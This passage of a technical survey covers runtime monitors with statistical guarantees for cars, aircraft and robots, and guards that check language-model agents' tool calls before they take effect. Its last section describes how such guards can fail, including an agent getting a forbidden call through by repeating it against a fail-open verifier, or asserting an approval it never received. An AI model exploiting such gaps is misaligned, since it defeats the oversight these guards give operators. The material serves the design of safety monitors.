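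*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a monitor that works this way and gives its verdicts a statistical guarantee. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, predicts the missing states from the prefix. The monitor appends these predictions to the prefix and computes the robustness of the complete trace as usual.

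The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor also needs an estimate of how large the error could be. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, computes this estimate from the predictor's errors on earlier runs.

### Turning past errors into a bound

In the direct method, engineers calibrate the error in robustness itself:

1. They divide the recorded runs into a training set and a calibration set, and train the LSTM on the first.
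2. They cut off each calibration run at the moment when the monitor will make its prediction, and let the LSTM predict the rest. The error is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort the errors and choose one as the bound C. With K calibration runs and a permitted error rate δ, it is the error at rank (K+1)(1−δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
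4. In a new run, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted robustness. If the result is above zero, it certifies that the rule will hold.

With 200 calibration runs and an error rate of 5 per cent, the rank is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191, so C is the 191st smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 191 is 191/201, or just over 95 per cent. This argument does not depend on how good the LSTM is, but a poor one makes larger errors, which raises C and leads to fewer certificates.

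Suppose the 191st smallest error is 0.4 and the predicted robustness of a new run is 0.3. The lower bound is then −0.1, so the monitor cannot certify the run and returns "unknown", even though the LSTM predicts that the rule will hold. If the predicted robustness were 0.6, the lower bound would be 0.2 and the monitor would certify the run.

The published method computes only a lower bound on robustness, so it never gives a confident "false". Engineers could add that verdict by also calibrating how far predictions fall below the true robustness. If that bound were 0.2, a predicted robustness below −0.2 would mean "false", and values from −0.2 to 0.4 would remain "unknown".

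The earlier monitor with a braking model checked whether any commands could still satisfy the rule. The LSTM monitor estimates whether the learned controller will satisfy it, which can produce a much earlier warning. For the car that drives at a constant speed towards an obstacle, an LSTM trained on similar runs could predict the collision at second 0, when the fallback could still stop the car with 20 metres to spare. However, a certificate from this monitor does not show that the fallback could still recover from the current state. If a controller usually steers around obstacles, the monitor may certify a state from which a fallback that only brakes can no longer stop in time.

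### Calibrating the predicted states

The direct method does not show which condition led to its verdict. The indirect method first calibrates the predicted states, so that each future state has its own error bound. The monitor then computes the robustness from the least favourable state within each bound. For example, if the predicted gap in 4 seconds' time is 3 metres and its bound is 0.8 metres, the monitor uses 2.2 metres. When the monitor cannot certify a run, engineers can look up which condition was in doubt and when.

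This detail requires much more data because all the bounds must hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted error rate equally among the future steps, so a total of 5 per cent over 200 steps allows 0.025 per cent per step. A finite bound requires at least (1−δ)/δ calibration runs, where δ is the error rate. That is 19 runs for 5 per cent but 3,999 for 0.025 per cent. With 200 runs and the same 5 per cent total, the method gives finite bounds for only 10 future steps.

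Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, avoid splitting the allowed failure probability across steps. They divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step, then keep only the largest result from each run. Each run contributes a single number, so the 191st smallest of 200 is enough again, however many steps the prediction covers. The method is still more cautious than the direct one because it combines worst cases.

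### Tests with an aircraft and two neural drivers

Lindemann and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter, which has a conventional controller, during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required an altitude of at least 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or 2 seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, the direct method's error stayed within its bound in 96 of the 100 test runs. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. Its bound for each step was the largest error in the calibration set, even with 5,680 runs. Neither method certified a run that broke the rule.

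The second test used two neural networks that keep a car in its lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. One had learned by imitating expert driving. The other used a mathematical safety condition, called a control barrier function, that it had learned from expert demonstrations. Both had to steer through a long 180-degree left turn from varying starting positions, with random noise added to their commands. For each controller, the team recorded 1,000 runs and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

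Both rules applied from the tenth second of driving onwards:

- **Safety:** the car's distance from the lane centre never exceeds 2.25.
- **Recovery:** whenever the distance reaches 1.25 or more, a 5-second phase at or below 1.25 begins within 5 seconds.

The monitor made one prediction per run, at about the same place in the turn for both controllers. CARLA simulations run in real time, so collecting data was slow, and the team had too few calibration runs for the indirect method. The table shows the direct method's results at an error rate of 5 per cent.

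| Rule | Controller | Test runs within the error bound | Certified runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | imitation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Safety | barrier function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Recovery | imitation | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Recovery | barrier function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The last two columns differ because an error beyond the bound often does no harm. If the predicted robustness is 1.5 and the actual value is 0.8, the error of 0.7 exceeds a bound of 0.4, but the rule still holds.

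The 92 successes in 100 runs fall below the guaranteed 95 per cent, but this is weak evidence against the method, because a true rate of 95 per cent would produce 92 or fewer about one time in eight. Overall, the results match the theory well. They do not show how a guard would perform, because the team compared predictions with recorded runs and no fallback ever took over.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

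The guarantee holds on average over runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that it does not apply to an individual run of a robot. Suppose 5 per cent of runs take place in fog, and the prediction error exceeds the bound in all of these but never in clear weather. The monitor still meets its guarantee, although its bound fails in every foggy run.

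More than 5 per cent of certificates can be wrong, because the 95 per cent guarantee covers all runs, not just the certified ones. The theorem in the original paper is easy to misread, since it gives a 95 per cent probability that the rule holds if the monitor certifies the run, but the paper explains in a footnote that the probabilities are unconditional. For example, if a monitor certifies 100 of 1,000 runs and 50 of those break the rule, half of its certificates are wrong. The guarantee allows this because those 50 runs are only 5 per cent of the total.

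The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might collect, but in practice they collect one and keep using it, so the true rate depends partly on luck. With 200 runs and a target of 95 per cent, the true rate for a particular set usually lies between about 92 and 98 per cent. A stricter version of the method uses a higher rank to limit the risk that the true rate falls below the target. The simplest such version needs more than 600 calibration runs to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 per cent.

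Repeated checks are a bigger problem for a guard, because the bound in the CARLA test covers one prediction at one fixed time, while a guard makes a new prediction every fraction of a second. If it makes ten predictions and each error has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 50 per cent. Engineers can correct for this by taking the largest error from all the checks in each calibration run. The 191st smallest of these 200 values is then a bound that holds for every check in a new run with 95 per cent probability. This correction makes the bound larger, and the camera-style monitors described below show how much larger it can be.

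### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. But calibration runs often come from a simulator, and a real car will meet different roads and weather. Statisticians call this mismatch a distribution shift.

Installing the guard can cause such a shift. Suppose the neural network drives alone in all the calibration runs. If a fallback brakes the car and then returns control, the network continues from a position and speed that may not occur in any of those runs. Engineers could record new runs with the guard active, but they would have to record them again whenever they changed the switching rule.

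Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to deployments that differ from calibration by no more than a known amount. One measure they use is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of runs give to the same event. If the distance is 0.02, an event with a probability of 3 per cent in calibration has at most a 5 per cent probability in deployment. To guarantee at most 5 per cent in deployment, the monitor calibrates for 3 per cent. With 200 calibration runs, it uses the 195th smallest error instead of the 191st.

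Once the distance reaches 0.05, the monitor would have to calibrate for an error rate of zero, which no finite bound can guarantee, even with more data. Engineers then have to accept a higher error rate or collect calibration runs that resemble the deployment more closely.

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction with an allowed error rate of 20 per cent. In a simple example, they added random noise to the altitude of one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. They estimated the distance at 0.142. The direct method reached the guaranteed 80 per cent only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it without the correction because they were already conservative enough.

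Zhao and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector at moderate speed and then put it down at a target. In deployment, the range of starting positions for the box shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. The estimated distance for the direct method was 0.051, so at an error rate of 5 per cent even this small change would have ruled out a finite bound. They left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box near the target, so the test does not cover the failures that a guard would most need to predict.

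The main difficulty is knowing the size of the shift. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of runs under the deployment conditions, which engineers usually do not have before deployment. The size is also hard to guess. In an example from the 2024 survey, changing an F-16's average starting altitude from 1,000 to 998 feet and its average speed from 650 to 651 feet per second already gives an estimated distance of 0.129. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact size is often unknown beforehand and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. The guarantee then holds only if engineers choose a large enough value.

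Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such value. It enlarges the bound whenever a prediction error exceeds it and slowly reduces it otherwise. Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over a long period. A guard that relied on it would adjust to a shift only after its bound had failed, and the first failure could lead to a crash.

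### Many rules from one set of images

All these monitors read the vehicle's state directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* applies conformal prediction to monitors that must estimate distances and speeds from images alone. The rules are about the past, for example that the space in front has been clear for the last 16 steps. The uncertainty comes from the images, not the future, so a certificate confirms only that the rule has held so far.

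Engineers can also change the rule without retraining the network. The paper compares two ways to achieve this:

- The rolling monitor estimates seven current quantities from the latest images, such as the clearance in front. It stores these estimates and evaluates the rule on the stored values.
- The semantic monitor directly estimates the robustness of 70 simple rules. These apply "always" or "eventually" to each of the seven quantities over five different time windows. It combines them with "and" and "or" to form larger rules.

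One calibration can cover all these combinations because "and" takes the minimum of its parts and "or" takes the maximum. If no part is overestimated by more than 0.5, neither the minimum nor the maximum can be. The monitor therefore needs only one bound on the largest error among the parts, after scaling them to make them comparable. The paper's published results instead use a smaller bound for each rule, which software recalculates from stored errors. These results show the benefit of not having to retrain or collect new data, but a single bound for all rules would be at least as large and would certify less.

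In the first test, a simulated robot crosses the paths of three pedestrians, and the monitors receive small overhead images. The table shows the results for the rule that the space in front has always been clear, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The rule held at practically every moment, so an ideal monitor would have certified it almost 100 per cent of the time.

| Steps the rule looks back | Error bound, rolling | Error bound, semantic | Moments certified, rolling | Moments certified, semantic |
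|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The rolling monitor has the smaller bound over short windows because seven current values are easier to learn than 70 summaries. Over 16 steps, its bound must cover the worst of 17 separate estimates, so a single bad estimate can make it large. The semantic monitor estimates the minimum over the whole window at once, so its bound grows much less as the window lengthens.

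The second test used real traffic recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The monitors received small overhead images that software drew from the vehicles' recorded positions, and again no camera footage. For the same rule, the semantic monitor had the smaller bound at every window length, with 0.81 against 0.91 for one step and 1.91 against 2.94 for 16 steps. Calibration and test scenes came from the same part of the data set, so the test does not show how the monitors would perform under a distribution shift.

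These figures apply to one randomly chosen moment in each run. The paper also reports results for the stronger guarantee, which covers all moments of a run together. The difference is clearest for one of the safety-critical rules in the Waymo test, which held at 96 per cent of all moments:

| Guarantee | Monitor | Share of all moments certified | Share of unsafe moments certified |
|---|---|---|---|
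| Random moment | semantic | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Random moment | rolling | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Whole run | semantic | 52.0% | 0% |
| Whole run | rolling | 46.1% | 0% |

With the weaker guarantee, the semantic monitor certified almost a third of the moments at which the vehicle was breaking the rule. The guarantee still held, because it counts all moments equally and violations were rare. This would be a serious failure for a guard, whose purpose is to catch those rare violations.

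With the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified an unsafe moment as safe in the test, but the semantic monitor returned "uncertain" at 48 per cent of moments and the rolling monitor at 54 per cent. Both monitors return only "safe" or "uncertain", so a definite violation and an imprecise estimate produce the same verdict. A guard that switched to the fallback at every "uncertain" verdict would do so about half the time, although the vehicle broke the rule at only 4 per cent of moments.

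## Robot policies: whether an alarm leaves time to recover

A statistical guarantee limits how often a monitor is wrong, but even a correct warning is useless if the fallback can no longer prevent the failure. Two studies from October 2026 measured whether robots could still recover when the alarm came. Their monitors are learned failure detectors, which estimate from experience whether a run is going wrong instead of checking a temporal-logic rule. But a guard that acts on a timed rule can also raise the alarm too late for recovery.

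### Replaying failed runs from checkpoints

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled a simulated robot arm that had 220 steps to finish each task. All 262 failures were runs that exceeded this limit. The method has four steps:

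1. During each run, the simulator saves the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. After a failure, the team restores each checkpoint and replays the rest of the run several times, with small random disturbances. Under "Continue" the policy simply carries on, and under "Recover" a scripted recovery routine steps in.
3. A checkpoint counts as recoverable if at least half of its replays finish the task in time.
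4. The latest recoverable checkpoint is the last recoverable state for that intervention.

This requires only an even chance of finishing the task, so it is a weaker notion than the recoverable set in the braking example, which required a guarantee of safety.

The comparison is valid only if a restored checkpoint behaves like the original run. In 3,000 test replays, the simulated joints followed the recorded movement exactly. No physical robot could be reset this precisely, which is why the study used only simulation.

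### How the fallback changes what is recoverable

The table shows how many failures had at least one recoverable checkpoint. LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated tasks under varied conditions. For the last two rows, the team weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements.

| Setting | Failures | Recoverable with Continue | Recoverable with Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
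| π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, 52 of the 66 failures had no checkpoint from which the policy had an even chance of succeeding on its own, and the other 14 were borderline. When the team replayed 61 of the failures without disturbances, Continue never succeeded, so the small disturbances had turned some of these runs into successes. Recover still had qualifying checkpoints in 31 of the 61.

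A guard that could choose between Continue and Recover would have had a recoverable checkpoint in 34 of the 66 failures. The usual 95 per cent confidence intervals are 40 to 63 per cent for this figure and 13 to 33 per cent for 14 out of 66. Both are probably too narrow, because the runs are variants of only ten tasks.

Recover also left more time. The median last recoverable state was at step 44 with Continue and step 64 with Recover. In the 13 failures that were recoverable either way, the last recoverable state came later with Recover in 11 cases and earlier in two, with a median gain of 40 steps. With Continue, it typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object. When the robot later dropped the object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after the last recoverable state, so a monitor that waited for the drop would have been too late.

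With the weakened policies, Recover did worse than Continue, possibly because many of these failures were due to chance, so another attempt by the policy often worked, while the scripted routine used up some of the remaining time. A guard with this routine would therefore help one policy and harm another, even if its alarms were equally good for both.

### How many alarms came too late

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time of the alarm with the time of the last recoverable state in every failure that had both. With Continue, every monitor they tested was late in more than half of these failures. The exact share is uncertain because the groups are small. The first setting has at most 14 such failures, and if 10 of 14 alarms were late, for example, the 95 per cent interval would run from 45 to 88 per cent.

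One of the monitors counts the steps since the robot last made progress. In the first setting it detected 88 per cent of all failures, but on average only at step 133, long after the median last recoverable state, even with Recover.

Alarms are late partly because the chance to recover often ends early in the run. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also be late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures. A late share of 70 per cent therefore does not prove that a monitor is worse than chance, but it still means that most alarms come too late for a guard to help.

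Standard detection scores can hide this problem. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so a step counter could separate failures from successes perfectly. The progress monitor scored 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 0.637 when the team used only the early part of each run.

### When an alarm costs more than it saves

An alarm can also be correct and early but not worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a guard that stops the robot and resets the task. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run.

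A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time, equivalent to at most 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds a full reset, and the robot has to start again. In the first setting, about 137 of 1,000 runs fail. A detector that stopped all of them immediately would save the equivalent of 31 resets. It would lose this gain if it also stopped 24 to 29 successful runs, or 2.8 to 3.3 per cent of them.

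The progress monitor stopped 7.25 per cent of successful runs, although the team had set its threshold for 5 per cent. Per 1,000 runs, it saved time worth about 11 resets and caused about 63 unnecessary ones. Overall, it was worse than never intervening by the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0294 to 0.1392. Using Recover instead of a reset cut the monitors' net losses by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening with either of the two unweakened policies on LIBERO-Plus.

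The weakened policies failed more often, and with them one type of monitor did lower the cost in three of six tests. If a failure could injure somebody, stopping early would save much more than time. These results are therefore not a reason to leave guards off dangerous machines, but they show that engineers have to assess the alarm and the response together.

### A humanoid that falls back when uncertain

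The second study, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tests a guard that treats uncertainty as a reason to switch. The robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. One learned policy makes it walk, and another, the fallback, brings it to a balanced stand.

The monitor is a network that estimates whether the balancing policy could steady the robot within 3 seconds. It takes the robot's height, tilt, speeds and joint positions and returns a single number. Zero or less means the state is recoverable, and a number near 1 means a fall is almost certain.

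A network can also return a favourable value for a state unlike anything in its training data. To detect this, the team trained a second network to reproduce the first one's values on the same data. The two networks agree on familiar states and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between them serves as a measure of uncertainty. The guard switches to the balancing policy if

value > −0.2 or uncertainty > 0.2.

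Setting the limit at −0.2 instead of zero leaves a margin, as the trigger set does in the braking example. At a value of −0.6, the robot keeps walking if the uncertainty is 0.05, but the guard switches if the uncertainty is 0.3, even though the value is favourable. The uncertainty threshold of 0.2 is not a probability, and neither the value nor the uncertainty has a conformal guarantee.

Such a guard would switch constantly if the training data covered only ordinary walking. The team therefore trained an "explorer" that pushes the simulated robot and shifts its hip movements to reach unfamiliar states. They simulated the balancing policy from these states, retrained the monitor and repeated the process for 30 rounds. In a test with strong pushes, the share of recoverable states that the monitor identified rose from 67 to 89 per cent. About 6 per cent of the states it classified as recoverable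 were not.

### Falls and switches in simulation

For the main test, Feng and colleagues simulated 4,096 walks for each level of disturbance. In each walk, a push of random duration hit the pelvis, torso or a foot. They tested a healthy walking policy and a degraded one that received very noisy sensor data with occasional blackouts. All figures in the table are percentages of simulated walks.

| Longest push | Healthy: falls without guard | Healthy: falls with guard | Healthy: switched | Degraded: falls without guard | Degraded: falls with guard | Degraded: switched |
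|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 93.3 |
| 0.10 s | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 11.7 | 93.8 |
| 0.20 s | 5.9 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 43.6 | 16.0 | 94.1 |
| 0.30 s | 12.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 20.8 | 94.8 |

With the healthy policy, the guard never interrupted an undisturbed walk. It did considerably better than the image-based monitors in the previous section, which returned "uncertain" about half the time under their stronger guarantee. This suggests that a guard can fall back when uncertain without stopping normal operation, as long as its training covers normal operation well.

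Under the strongest pushes, the guard switched in 20.2 per cent of the healthy policy's walks and reduced the fall rate by 3.3 percentage points, preventing roughly one fall for every six switches. With the degraded policy and no pushes, it prevented about one fall for every four switches. However, it took over in 93 per cent of these walks, although only 35 per cent would have ended in a fall without it. The large reduction in falls may justify so many switches in an early prototype, but in regular use they would be a reason to repair the walking policy.

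The switching rates combine both conditions, so they don't show how many switches were due to uncertainty alone. Running the same test without the uncertainty threshold would show this.

Another weakness is that the guard hands control to the balancing policy in unfamiliar states, even though it treats them as states from which that policy may fail. Balancing may still be better than walking on, and the lower fall rates suggest that switching helps overall. But nobody has shown that switching is safe in unfamiliar states.

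Under the strongest pushes, the healthy robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after the value reached 0.9. This interval does not measure how early the guard switched to the balancing policy. At 0.9 the balancing policy is very unlikely to save the robot, so this warning comes too late for the fallback in the test. It might be early enough for a different fallback, such as a controlled fall that protects the robot and people nearby.

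Feng and colleagues also demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 robot, but without measuring fall rates. They expect fewer falls on hardware than in simulation because their simulation was deliberately harsh, but they have not tested this.

### When the fallback itself may fail

A guard can check whether its fallback still works and use another if it does not. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, built such a guard for a G1 humanoid responding to an emergency stop command. One network estimates the probability that the robot can stop upright, and another estimates how close it is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been good at each of the last five control steps, a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which lets it sink to the ground.

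In a simulated test, 797 of 16,161 attempts to stop would have ended in a fall. The guard wrongly approved 31 of these, or 3.9 per cent, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, almost 10 per cent of the total. Each of those rejections would have sent a robot to the ground unnecessarily, which is a serious drawback here of using the fallback whenever the estimates are in doubt. On states taken from recordings of human movement, which differed from the training data, a check that required both estimates to agree approved 18.5 per cent of the failures.

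The team also triggered 150 stops on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements. The movement that the monitor rated most difficult led to the most failures, 28. The three it rated easiest led to between one and three each, though the easiest led to slightly more than the other two. For the remaining movement, the paper reports both one failure and a failure rate of 50 per cent, which conflict. The team did not record the robot's posture and inferred the failures from the monitor's own output, so the trial is weak evidence that the monitor is accurate.

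It is better to trigger an emergency stop while the robot can still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that itself triggers the stop when the estimated chance of a safe stop falls below a limit. They define that chance for one particular stopping controller, so changing that controller requires a new monitor.

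### Setting the deadline in a timed rule

For a warning to be useful, it has to satisfy a simple condition:

time of alarm + delay before the fallback acts < time of the last recoverable state.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to evaluate a monitor for a simulated household robot. The robot's policy issues actions in blocks of 50 and receives no new images while the robot carries out a block. The monitor compares the camera images with what the actions should have caused, and an alarm makes the policy rewrite the remaining actions. In tests with disturbances such as a displaced object, the monitor raised a timely alarm for 77.9 per cent of the failures. The median reserve after subtracting the delay was 13.2 steps, or about 1.3 seconds.

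When the new actions were available immediately, 55.8 per cent of the disturbed runs succeeded. This fell to 47.6 per cent with a delay of 3 steps and to 31.4 per cent with a delay of 10 steps, or one second. A robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next regular block of actions succeeded in 34.0 per cent of the runs, so reacting to a correct alarm after a one-second delay was slightly worse than ignoring it.

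Engineers can also measure the last moment when stopping helps on a real robot. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (*PREFAIL*, 2026) used an arm that carries a box on a tray at full speed. After the box fell off, they repeated the movement and pressed the emergency stop at different times to narrow down the last moment at which stopping kept the box on the tray. They count any later alarm as an error. On real recordings, one version of their monitor raised its correct alarms after 93 per cent of the available time on average. They consider this a strength because the robot works undisturbed for longer, but it leaves little time to spare. If the last useful stop came after 0.5 seconds, the remaining 7 per cent would be 35 milliseconds, about one camera frame.

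Their search assumes that once stopping fails to save the box, it also fails at every later moment, which is not true of every task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures more closely and found clear evidence in 8 that recoverability under Recover had not simply declined over time. Recovery can be impossible for a while and then become possible again, for instance if an arm first has to move clear of an obstacle. Long and colleagues mention the same possibility for humanoids. An alarm raised before the last recoverable state can therefore still come when recovery would fail, so a guard should also check whether the current state is recoverable.

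For a temporal-logic monitor, the condition limits how late the deadlines in the rule can be. The robot arm's task corresponds to F[0,220](task finished), which stays unknown until step 220 of a failed run, when it becomes false. With Recover, the median last recoverable state was at step 64, so the verdict would typically come 156 steps too late.

An earlier milestone, such as F[0,d](object gripped), can give a useful warning if engineers choose d to suit the fallback. With Recover, the last recoverable state came at step 32 or later in about three quarters of the recoverable failures. If the guard needs 3 steps to react, d can be at most 28 to leave time in these cases. With Continue, the corresponding limit would be 24, because recovery became unlikely sooner. Engineers would also need to check in how many successful runs the robot grips the object after step d, since each would cause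 a false alarm.

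## Tool calls by language-model agents

The robot guards in the previous section often acted too late because the robot kept moving while the evidence built up. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to delete a record or send an email. A guard between the agent and the tool can hold each call until a monitor has checked it. A held call has no effect, so the guard can wait for a verdict and still prevent the harm.

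An agent's trace consists of events such as "approval completed" or "report requested", rather than the distances and speeds in a car's trace. There is usually no margin to measure, so the rules concern the order of events and the data they carry.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a framework that lets different kinds of monitor guard the same agent. The paper's main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, creating a checkpoint, applying a destructive repair and sending a report to an outside address. AgenticRV can hold calls to tools that engineers have wrapped in its code, including requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can only observe other events, such as status updates from a remote agent, and it cannot block a call that has already gone out.

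### Approval within six steps, a checkpoint within three

The incident-response agent has to obey this rule at every step:

(remediate implies (O≤6 approval and O≤3 checkpoint)) and (report implies not secret)

The formula O≤k p means that p held at the current step or at one of the previous k steps. Remediation therefore needs an approval within the last 6 steps and a checkpoint within the last 3. A report must not contain secrets.

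The monitor counts one step when the guard holds a request and another when a tool call completes successfully, so steps do not measure elapsed time. Approval and the checkpoint count only once they are complete, because requesting approval does not mean it was granted. The monitor checks remediation and reporting calls when the agent requests them, before they take effect.

The table counts the steps for a workflow with one diagnostic call and for one with two.

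| Event | One diagnostic call | Two diagnostic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Approval completes | step 0 | step 0 |
| First diagnostic call (request, completion) | steps 1 and 2 | steps 1 and 2 |
| Second diagnostic call (request, completion) | none | steps 3 and 4 |
| Checkpoint (request, completion) | steps 3 and 4 | steps 5 and 6 |
| Agent requests remediation | step 5: permit | step 7: reject |

Ferrando tested a safe and a stale workflow with these same distances of 5 and 7 steps. The bounds of 6 and 3 are illustrative and do not come from real incident-response requirements.

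Blocked requests also use up steps. Suppose the agent makes one diagnostic call after the approval and then requests remediation without a checkpoint. The guard blocks this request at step 3. The agent creates the checkpoint in steps 4 and 5 and requests remediation again at step 6, the last step at which the approval is valid. If it had repeated the blocked request once before creating the checkpoint, its next request would have come at step 7 and needed a new approval.

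### Preconditions and deadlines

When the agent requests remediation, everything the rule depends on has already happened. The rule therefore has a horizon of zero, and no continuation can change the verdict for this request. This rule was about the past from the start, whereas translating a future rule into a past one only postpones its verdict, as the minimum-gap example showed.

A guard that can only block tool calls cannot enforce a deadline. Suppose every remediation must be followed by a report within 6 steps. When the agent requests remediation, the verdict on this rule is unknown, and it stays unknown until the agent sends the report or the sixth step passes. If the agent doesn't send the report in time, the verdict turns false, but the guard has nothing to block because the violation is a missing call. Blocking the agent's other calls would not send the report.

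Engineers can turn part of the deadline into a precondition, for example by forbidding a second remediation until the agent has reported the first. The guard can reach a definite verdict on this rule at each request. The rule limits the damage from a missing report but cannot guarantee that the agent sends one.

### What the monitor has to see

Engineers may want to filter out events that seem irrelevant, such as diagnostic calls. In the table above, this would put the remediation request at step 3 in both workflows, so the monitor would accept the stale approval, even after a hundred diagnostic calls. Conversely, if the monitor also counted every read of the agent's memory, a recent approval could look stale.

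Ferrando gives a general condition for safe filtering. A monitor's view is sufficient for a rule if any two prefixes with the same view also have the same correct answer. An exact monitor exists precisely when this condition holds, since it can then in principle look up the correct answer for each view. If two prefixes share a view but need different answers, any monitor limited to that view must get one of them wrong.

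Whether the view is sufficient depends on the rule. Leaving out diagnostic calls makes it insufficient for "approval within the last 6 steps", but not for "approval at some point in the past". Time stamps would also solve this problem, because removing an event does not change the time between the others. Step counts also leave out idle time, so an approval that is five steps old may be a week old. Time stamps would fix this too, and Ferrando notes that a limit in real time requires a monitor that reads them.

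The monitor's view must also come from a source that the agent cannot make up. The model's claim that somebody has approved the remediation does not count as approval. The application has to validate the approval itself and pass the result to the monitor.

### Permit, reject, inconclusive or error

AgenticRV translates each monitor's own outputs into a common set of verdicts. Reelay, an existing monitoring tool, checks the temporal rule and returns "satisfied" or "violation". A second monitor, a short program, checks each report's text and destination and returns "ok", "unsafe_destination" or "secret_content". "Satisfied" and "ok" become permit, and the other three become reject. The common set also includes inconclusive, for a monitor that cannot reach a verdict, and error, for one that fails. In the tests, a single reject verdict blocks the call.

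The last two verdicts do not determine what happens to the call, so engineers must choose whether the guard fails open (releases the call) or fails closed (blocks it). This choice also applies when a monitor misses its deadline. The guard can fail closed only on calls it can hold.

For a precondition, failing closed on an inconclusive verdict is usually the better choice. Future events cannot make the verdict inconclusive, so the cause is probably missing evidence or a faulty monitor. This reasoning does not apply to a three-valued monitor for "always", which returns "?" throughout every run that obeys the rule. For such a safety rule, the guard should treat "?" as permit, because it only has to check whether the current call breaks the rule. A guard can also refuse on a merely presumptive verdict, as the planner in the next section does.

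*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the fail-closed principle to individual pieces of data. Its guard checks tool calls against past-time rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It treats missing or malformed data as an error and allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error. Suppose a policy allows a refund if the order has not been cancelled, and the order's status is missing. A guard that treated "cancelled" as false when the status was missing would allow the refund, but LeanGuard blocks it.

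A guard can also fail open when the verdict is a clear rejection. In the experiments in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks each proposed action and sends rejected ones back for revision. After three failed attempts in a turn, the last proposal goes ahead anyway so that the conversation can continue. Sah and colleagues count any resulting violation as unsafe, so this does not distort their results, but if a deployed guard did the same, an agent could get a forbidden call through by repeating it.

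### When blocking prevents every violation

Ferrando proves that blocking works under stated conditions. Let L be the set of permitted sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and it is prefix-closed, which means that cutting a permitted sequence short always leaves a permitted one. The sequence of completed effects then stays in L throughout the run if four assumptions hold:

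- Every effect passes through a point where the guard can hold it.
- The guard handles decisions and effects one at a time, so it always checks against the effects that have really happened.
- A monitor whose answer the guard must wait for rejects every effect that would take the sequence out of L.
- A rejection or a monitor failure blocks the call, and the block works.

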